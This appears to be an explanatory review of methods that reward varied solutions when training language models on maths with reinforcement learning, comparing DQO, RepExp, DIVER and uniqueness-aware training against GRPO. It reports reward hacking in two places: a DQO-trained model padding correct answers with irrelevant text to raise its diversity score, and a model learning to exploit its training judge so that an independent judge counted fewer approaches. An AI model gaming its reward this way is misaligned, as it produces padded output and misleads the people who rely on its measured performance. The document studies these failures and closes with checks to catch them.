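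On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.7 per cent after training with a version of GRPO designed to encourage exploration. It averaged 42.3 per cent with the textual bonus, 43.0 with the equation bonus and 43.1 with both. On three tests outside mathematics, the combined bonus raised the average from 55.2 to 58.8 per cent. The largest reported gain in pass@32 was 6.7 points on AIME 2025, or two of the 30 problems.

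A language model ranked DIVER's solutions first in 76.4 per cent of comparisons, judging them on completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. Hu and colleagues argue from this result that these improvements go beyond surface variation, but a model that wrote the same excellent algebraic solution every time could come first on all four criteria.

### Embeddings

DQO, short for Diversity Quality Optimization, rewards a group of solutions for having embeddings that point in different directions. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, maximise

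sum of rewards + α log det(I + L) − β × KL divergence from the original model

L is the matrix of dot products between the embeddings, each scaled to length 1. SPREAD maximises the same determinant for activations. Without the identity matrix I, two identical embeddings would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

To find how much one solution contributes, DQO compares the determinant with and without it:

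bonus for a solution = log [det(I + L) / det(I + L without that solution)]

Suppose two algebraic solutions each have the embedding (1, 0) and a geometric one has (0, 1). The determinant for all three is 6. Removing one algebraic solution lowers it to 4, so each algebraic solution gets a reward of log(6/4), or 0.41. Removing the geometric solution lowers it to 3, so its reward is log(6/3), or 0.69.

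Average pairwise distance is simpler than the determinant, but a few distant clusters can maximise it. Four embeddings, two pointing one way and two the opposite way, have an average cosine distance of 1.33, compared with 1 for four embeddings at right angles to one another. The determinant favours the four separate directions, scoring them 16 and the two clusters 5. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit, two cities dominated its recommendations with pairwise distance, while the determinant produced a much wider range.

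On the grade-school test GSM8K, DQO increased variety a little and solved more problems in ten attempts:

| Training | Distinct four-word sequences | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.32 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 0.38 | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |

The scores in the middle column hardly change, and the entropy bonus did slightly better than DQO on pass@10. A third alternative, which favours improbable correct solutions, raised the share of distinct sequences to 0.86 but solved only 80.4 per cent of problems in ten attempts. So more varied text doesn't guarantee that a model will solve more problems. GSM8K is also a test of grade-school maths, which leaves little room for different approaches.

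DQO had a more serious failure with a simple correctness reward. The model learned to give the right answer and then add random or irrelevant text, which moved the embeddings apart. Chen and colleagues switched to a reward model, a trained scorer that rates the whole response, but they acknowledge that this limits the method's use in reasoning tasks.

### Hidden states

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model's own activations instead of a separate embedding model. Its method, RepExp, averages the last-layer activations over all tokens of a solution and compresses the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. It then measures how poorly the solutions seen so far cover the direction of h.

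The measure comes from linear regression. Suppose some unknown property of a solution is θ·h, where θ is a list of unknown weights. Before any observations, each weight has variance 1/λ. Observing a solution with hidden state hⱼ, with noise of variance 1, adds the matrix hⱼhⱼᵀ to the precision, the inverse of the uncertainty about θ. After several observations the precision is

Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

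The remaining uncertainty about θ is Σ⁻¹, so the variance of the prediction for a new solution is

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

This is called an elliptic bonus because all points with the same bonus lie on an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. A solution gets a large bonus when earlier solutions provide little information about it.

Take λ = 1 and a first solution at (2, 0). Then Σ has 5 and 1 on its diagonal, and three candidates score as follows:

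| Candidate | Bonus after one solution | Bonus after also choosing (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0/5 + 4/1 = 4 | already chosen |
| (0, 1.5) | 0/5 + 2.25/1 = 2.25 | 0/5 + 2.25/5 = 0.45 |
| (2, 1) | 4/5 + 1/1 = 1.8 | 4/5 + 1/5 = 1 |

The method picks (0, 2), which changes the diagonal of Σ to 5 and 5. The candidate (0, 1.5) had ranked second, but it points in the same direction as (0, 2), so its bonus drops sharply and (2, 1) now ranks above it.

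At test time, RepExp uses this procedure to select solutions from a large pool that the model has already written. Unlike SPREAD, it doesn't alter activations. Tuyls and colleagues counted how many selected solutions a checker had to examine before finding a correct one. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, checking was over 50 per cent more efficient than with random selection on two mathematics tests, a programming test and the number puzzle Game of 24, and the gains were largest on harder questions.

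The weakest models gained nothing from selection or did worse, perhaps because their activations contain less information about the reasoning. Selection also failed when the pool was sampled at a temperature of 1.5, probably because incoherent solutions looked novel. The method reduces the number of solutions to check, but the model still has to generate the whole pool. It therefore suits tasks where checking is expensive, such as protein design. In an experiment that used computer predictions in place of laboratory tests, it reduced the average number of protein sequences to check from 240.3 to 6.7.

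A version that adjusts token scores during generation does not need a pool. On 200 hard MATH problems, it solved fewer than ordinary sampling when both were given few attempts, and it overtook ordinary sampling only after more than 500 attempts.

In training, the bonus goes to every solution, right or wrong:

adjusted reward = correctness + β hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

Here Σ includes the whole group, so the bonus stays between 0 and 1. DIVER lost accuracy when its bonus applied to wrong solutions, but RepExp apparently did not, possibly because averaging over tokens gives no direct reward for length.

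Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured pass@k for up to 256 attempts. At large k, the model trained with GRPO scored below the original model, while the one trained with RepExp matched or exceeded it. On AIME 2024, the RepExp model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. The RepExp model's solutions were also less probable under the original model, which Tuyls and colleagues interpret as a sign that it discovered new behaviour. However, unusual wording would also lower the probability, and they did not count how many different approaches the solutions used.

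RepExp and DQO are more similar than they look. A standard identity for determinants shows that DQO's bonus equals log(1 + b), where b is the elliptic bonus of a solution's embedding relative to the rest of the group, with λ = 1. RepExp's training bonus with the same λ is b/(1 + b). Suppose the embeddings separated approaches perfectly, so that n solutions using the same approach shared one embedding of length 1, at right angles to all the others. DQO would then give each of them a bonus of log(1 + 1/n), and RepExp would give each 1/(n + 1). Both bonuses would be larger for rarer approaches, so the success of both methods depends mainly on whether the embeddings represent approaches.

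### Groups chosen by a judge

A judge can supply n directly. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, have a language model sort the eight solutions to each training problem by high-level strategy. Their method, uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, then divides each solution's GRPO score by a power of its group's size:

adjusted score = GRPO score / n^α

The exponent α lies between 0, which gives ordinary GRPO, and 1. Suppose five algebraic solutions and one geometric solution are correct, and two wrong solutions each form a group of their own. With α = 1 the scores are:

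| Solution | GRPO score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct algebraic solution | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| The correct geometric solution | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Each wrong solution | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The five algebraic solutions together now score the same as the single geometric one, which counteracts GRPO's tendency to favor common approaches.

The division also applies to wrong solutions. If one of the wrong solutions had used algebra, its group would have six members and its penalty would shrink to −0.29. A failed attempt at a new approach keeps the full −1.73, a penalty six times as large, which could discourage approaches that the model hasn't yet learned to carry out.

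The judge was a larger model from the same family as the one in training, such as Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen2.5-7B. For mathematics, Hu and colleagues trained on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems. They also trained on physics and medical questions. The table shows pass@k averaged over all budgets from 1 to 64 attempts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Uniqueness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
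| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 13.1% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.8% |
| Olympiad physics | 21.2% | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| Medical cases | 55.5% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

The method beat GRPO on every test and at every budget reported. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, its score averaged over 1 to 256 attempts only equalled the untrained model's. On Qwen3-8B, it did slightly better than two methods that preserve token-level randomness.

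Hu and colleagues checked approaches by hand, which is unusual. For 20 AIME problems, they collected human solutions, listed the distinct methods and counted how many of these each model used correctly in 32 attempts. The trained model used more methods than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five human methods and the untrained model found two.

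This evidence is encouraging but weak. If training had no effect, all four differences would still point the same way one time in eight. The comparison also gives each model 32 attempts rather than an equal number of correct solutions, so a more accurate model has more correct solutions in which a rare method can appear, even if it uses each method in the same proportions as before. The comparison is with the untrained model, so ordinary GRPO might have produced some of the same improvement.

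### Counting approaches after training

None of these studies shows that, when the number of correct solutions is equal, its reward produces more approaches than GRPO. Lee and colleagues tested this for DQO and DIVER. They trained two Qwen2.5 base models on the MATH training problems for 100 steps and measured accuracy on OlympiadBench. To measure coverage, they used up to 150 problems with several workable approaches, keeping only those for which every version of the smaller model produced at least 16 correct solutions.

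| Training | 3B: pass@1 | 3B: pass@32 | 3B: cov@16 | 7B: pass@1 | 7B: pass@32 | 7B: cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 66.2% | 1.51 |
| DIVER, textual | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 71.1% | 1.57 |

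Every kind of training reduced coverage. On the smaller model, GRPO nearly doubled pass@1 but lowered coverage by about half an approach per 16 correct solutions. DQO and the equation version of DIVER kept slightly more coverage than GRPO, but neither had a clear advantage when Lee and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds. Average coverage was then 1.71 for GRPO, 1.69 for DQO, 1.61 for textual DIVER and 1.75 for equation DIVER, and these differences were within the usual variation between runs. On the larger model, coverage for all three other methods was 0.2 to 0.25 lower than for GRPO, though Lee and colleagues report only one run of each.

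Longer training made the loss of coverage worse. After 200 steps, coverage on the smaller model was 1.45 with GRPO, 1.45 with textual DIVER and 1.59 with DQO. DQO's pass@1 was 25.9 per cent, no better than after 100 steps, while GRPO's had risen to 31.4 per cent.

In nearly every trained model, pass@32 rose while coverage fell, so a higher pass@k isn't evidence of more approaches. Most of the earlier evidence for rewarding different solutions is higher pass@k, so it doesn't show that the trained models use more approaches.

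DIVER preserved the kind of diversity it rewarded. Lee and colleagues found that 80.6 per cent of the rise in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 came from greater distance between solutions with the same approach. The rest came from greater distance between solutions with different approaches and a change in how many pairs of solutions shared an approach.

That figure doesn't prove that DIVER varies wording more within an approach than between approaches. When 16 solutions contain only one or two approaches, most pairs share one. If 80 per cent of pairs do, and rewording moves every pair apart equally, 80 per cent of the gain will come from same-approach pairs. The equation results are better evidence. Sets of four solutions that shared an approach contained increasingly varied equations, while sets that mixed two approaches changed little. Along with the fall in coverage, this suggests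 that the model learned to write the same approach in more ways.

### When a judge supplies the reward

If surface measures reward the wrong thing, rewarding a judge's groups should be better. Lee and colleagues tried this by replacing DIVER's bonus with one based on n, the number of correct solutions in a group. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did the sorting during training, because GPT-5.2 would have cost too much. They tested three formulas:

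- Linear: 1/n
- Square root: 1/√n
- Smoothed: √(3/(n + 2))

When eight correct solutions fall into two groups, the linear bonuses always add up to 2. The square-root bonuses add up to 4 for an even split and 3.65 for a split of seven and one, so a model gets more reward for using its approaches equally often. The smoothed version is less sensitive to small groups, which can appear by chance in eight samples.

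All three formulas left the 3-billion-parameter model with less coverage than GRPO when GPT-5.2 judged the results:

| Training | pass@1 | cov@16, Qwen judge | cov@16, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Square root | 29.7% | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed | 29.4% | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Linear | 29.5% | 1.71 | 1.49 |

Before training, the GPT judge found more approaches than the Qwen judge. The order reversed within the first few steps of training on the Qwen judge's groups. With the square-root formula, coverage fell by 18 per cent according to the Qwen judge and by 38 per cent according to the GPT judge, which was not used in training.

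Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences. It wrote solutions that the Qwen judge put in different groups but an independent judge classified as the same approach. The reversal is strong evidence for this, because a general loss of variety would have lowered both counts without changing their order. Even the Qwen judge's counts stayed close to GRPO's, so the reward mostly failed to raise the measure it was based on. The experiment covers one model size, and larger models could give a different result.

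### Why uniqueness-aware training might fare better

The failure looks like a contradiction of *Rewarding the Rare*, which used much the same idea and reported success. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Uniqueness-aware training | Judge reward of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-trained, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Base model, 3 billion parameters |
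| Judge during training | 32 to 72 billion parameters, same family | 35 billion parameters, same family |
| Mathematics problems | Harder levels of MATH | MATH training set |
| Solutions the judge sorts | All eight | Correct ones only |
| Use of group size | Divides the GRPO score | Adds a bonus to the reward |
| Main result | pass@k | cov@16 with a separate judge |
| Baseline for approaches | Untrained model | Untrained model and GRPO |

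The difference in evaluation alone could explain the disagreement. The models that Lee and colleagues trained with a judge also had higher pass@1 than GRPO, and two of the three had higher pass@32, so their experiment would have looked modestly successful if they had measured only accuracy. Uniqueness-aware training might show the same loss of coverage if a separate judge examined equal numbers of correct solutions. The hand count suggests otherwise, but it covers only 20 problems, which is too few to be conclusive.

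The form of the reward is the most plausible cause of a real difference. Suppose all eight solutions are correct and the judge puts seven in one group and one in another. GRPO gives every solution a score of zero. Uniqueness-aware training divides each score by the size of the solution's group, which still gives zero, so the model learns nothing from this problem. With an added bonus, the rewards differ slightly. DIVER's formula then divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which gives scores of 2.65 for the odd one out and −0.38 for the others, however small the bonus was. On easy problems, where every solution is correct, the judge's grouping therefore determines the update by itself, and an added bonus strongly pushes the model towards whatever makes the judge split a group.

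The choice of problems may add to this. Easier problems tend to have fewer workable approaches, so a model can often earn the bonus only by making one approach look like two. Hu and colleagues left out the two easiest levels of MATH. Their larger, instruction-trained models could probably also carry out more approaches, so a reward for rare ones could reinforce solutions that really differed.

The judges explain less of the difference between the two studies. Both studies used a judge from the same family as the model in training, and the two judges were roughly similar in size, but their instructions differed. Lee and colleagues had checked their wording against human labels with GPT-5.2 as the judge, so the Qwen judge may not have applied it as well. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may group solutions wrongly, particularly when approaches overlap.

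An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same model on the same problems separately with each form of reward, then having a judge not used in either training run assess the solutions. Repeating the experiment without the problems that the model always solves would show how much of the damage comes from updates based only on the judgments of the judge used in training.

### Checks for a new reward

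Someone who trains a model with a diversity reward can find most of these failures before relying on the result:

1. Use a judge from another model family that had no role in training, and compare its counts with those of the training judge at every saved checkpoint. If the gap between them shrinks or reverses, the model is probably learning the judge's preferences. The cost is modest. Lee and colleagues paid about 7 dollars per model to sort up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems with GPT-5.2.
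2. Have people label some pairs of solutions from the trained model. A judge that agreed with people about the original model's solutions may do worse on text that training has changed.
3. Measure coverage only over correct solutions, with the same number per problem for every model and the same set of problems. Otherwise wrong answers or a higher success rate can pass for variety.
4. Compare the result with ordinary GRPO as well as with the untrained model, and train each version with at least three seeds.
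5. Report pass@1 and pass@k as well, since they can reveal gains or losses on the hard problems that coverage leaves out.
6. Check whether a rise in textual or equation diversity occurs between approaches or only within them.
7. Track the length of solutions and read a sample, including any text after the final answer. Padding of the kind that DQO produced is easy for a person to spot, but it can raise an automatic diversity score.
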